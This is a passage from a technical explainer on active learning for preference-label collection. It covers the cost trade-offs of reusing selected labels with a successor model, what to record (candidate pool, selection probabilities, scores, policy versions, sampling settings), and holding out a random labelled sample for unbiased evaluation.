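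The calculation favours selection more if the successor can select its own extra labels. If selecting them halves the number it needs, a value of 1 gives a total of $7,500, and the saving disappears only when the old labels are worthless. If there is only an even chance of a successor, and its extra labels are chosen at random, selection still saves money on average unless the old labels are worthless or harmful. The example assumes that the values of labels add up, and it ignores computing costs and the ageing of the first model's responses.

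### What to record for the next model

The most useful thing to keep is the whole candidate pool, including the unlabelled pairs. The team can then use a successor model to score the pairs and choose more to label, and can check which subjects the first model's selections underrepresent.

When the program chooses a comparison, the team should record the probability with which it was chosen, because correction weights depend on these probabilities. The scores are also worth saving, since they show what the program favoured even when it always took the top candidates.

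To reproduce those scores, a team needs a record of the exact version of the policy in each round, not just the model's name, along with the reference model, $\beta$ and the sampling settings. The implicit reward depends on both models, and the responses depend on the sampling settings. With this record, the team can run the old and new models on the same unlabelled pool and compare their first batches before buying any labels.

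Finally, some of the labelled comparisons should be a random sample, marked as random. In the cost example, making 1,000 of the labels random would raise the first model's total from 5,000 to 5,500, since a random label is half as useful as a selected one. The team could train one version of the successor on 800 of the random comparisons and another on 800 selected ones, then test both on the remaining 200 random comparisons. A test this small would probably detect a loss of nine points, like the CNN's on customer reviews, but not a loss of one point.
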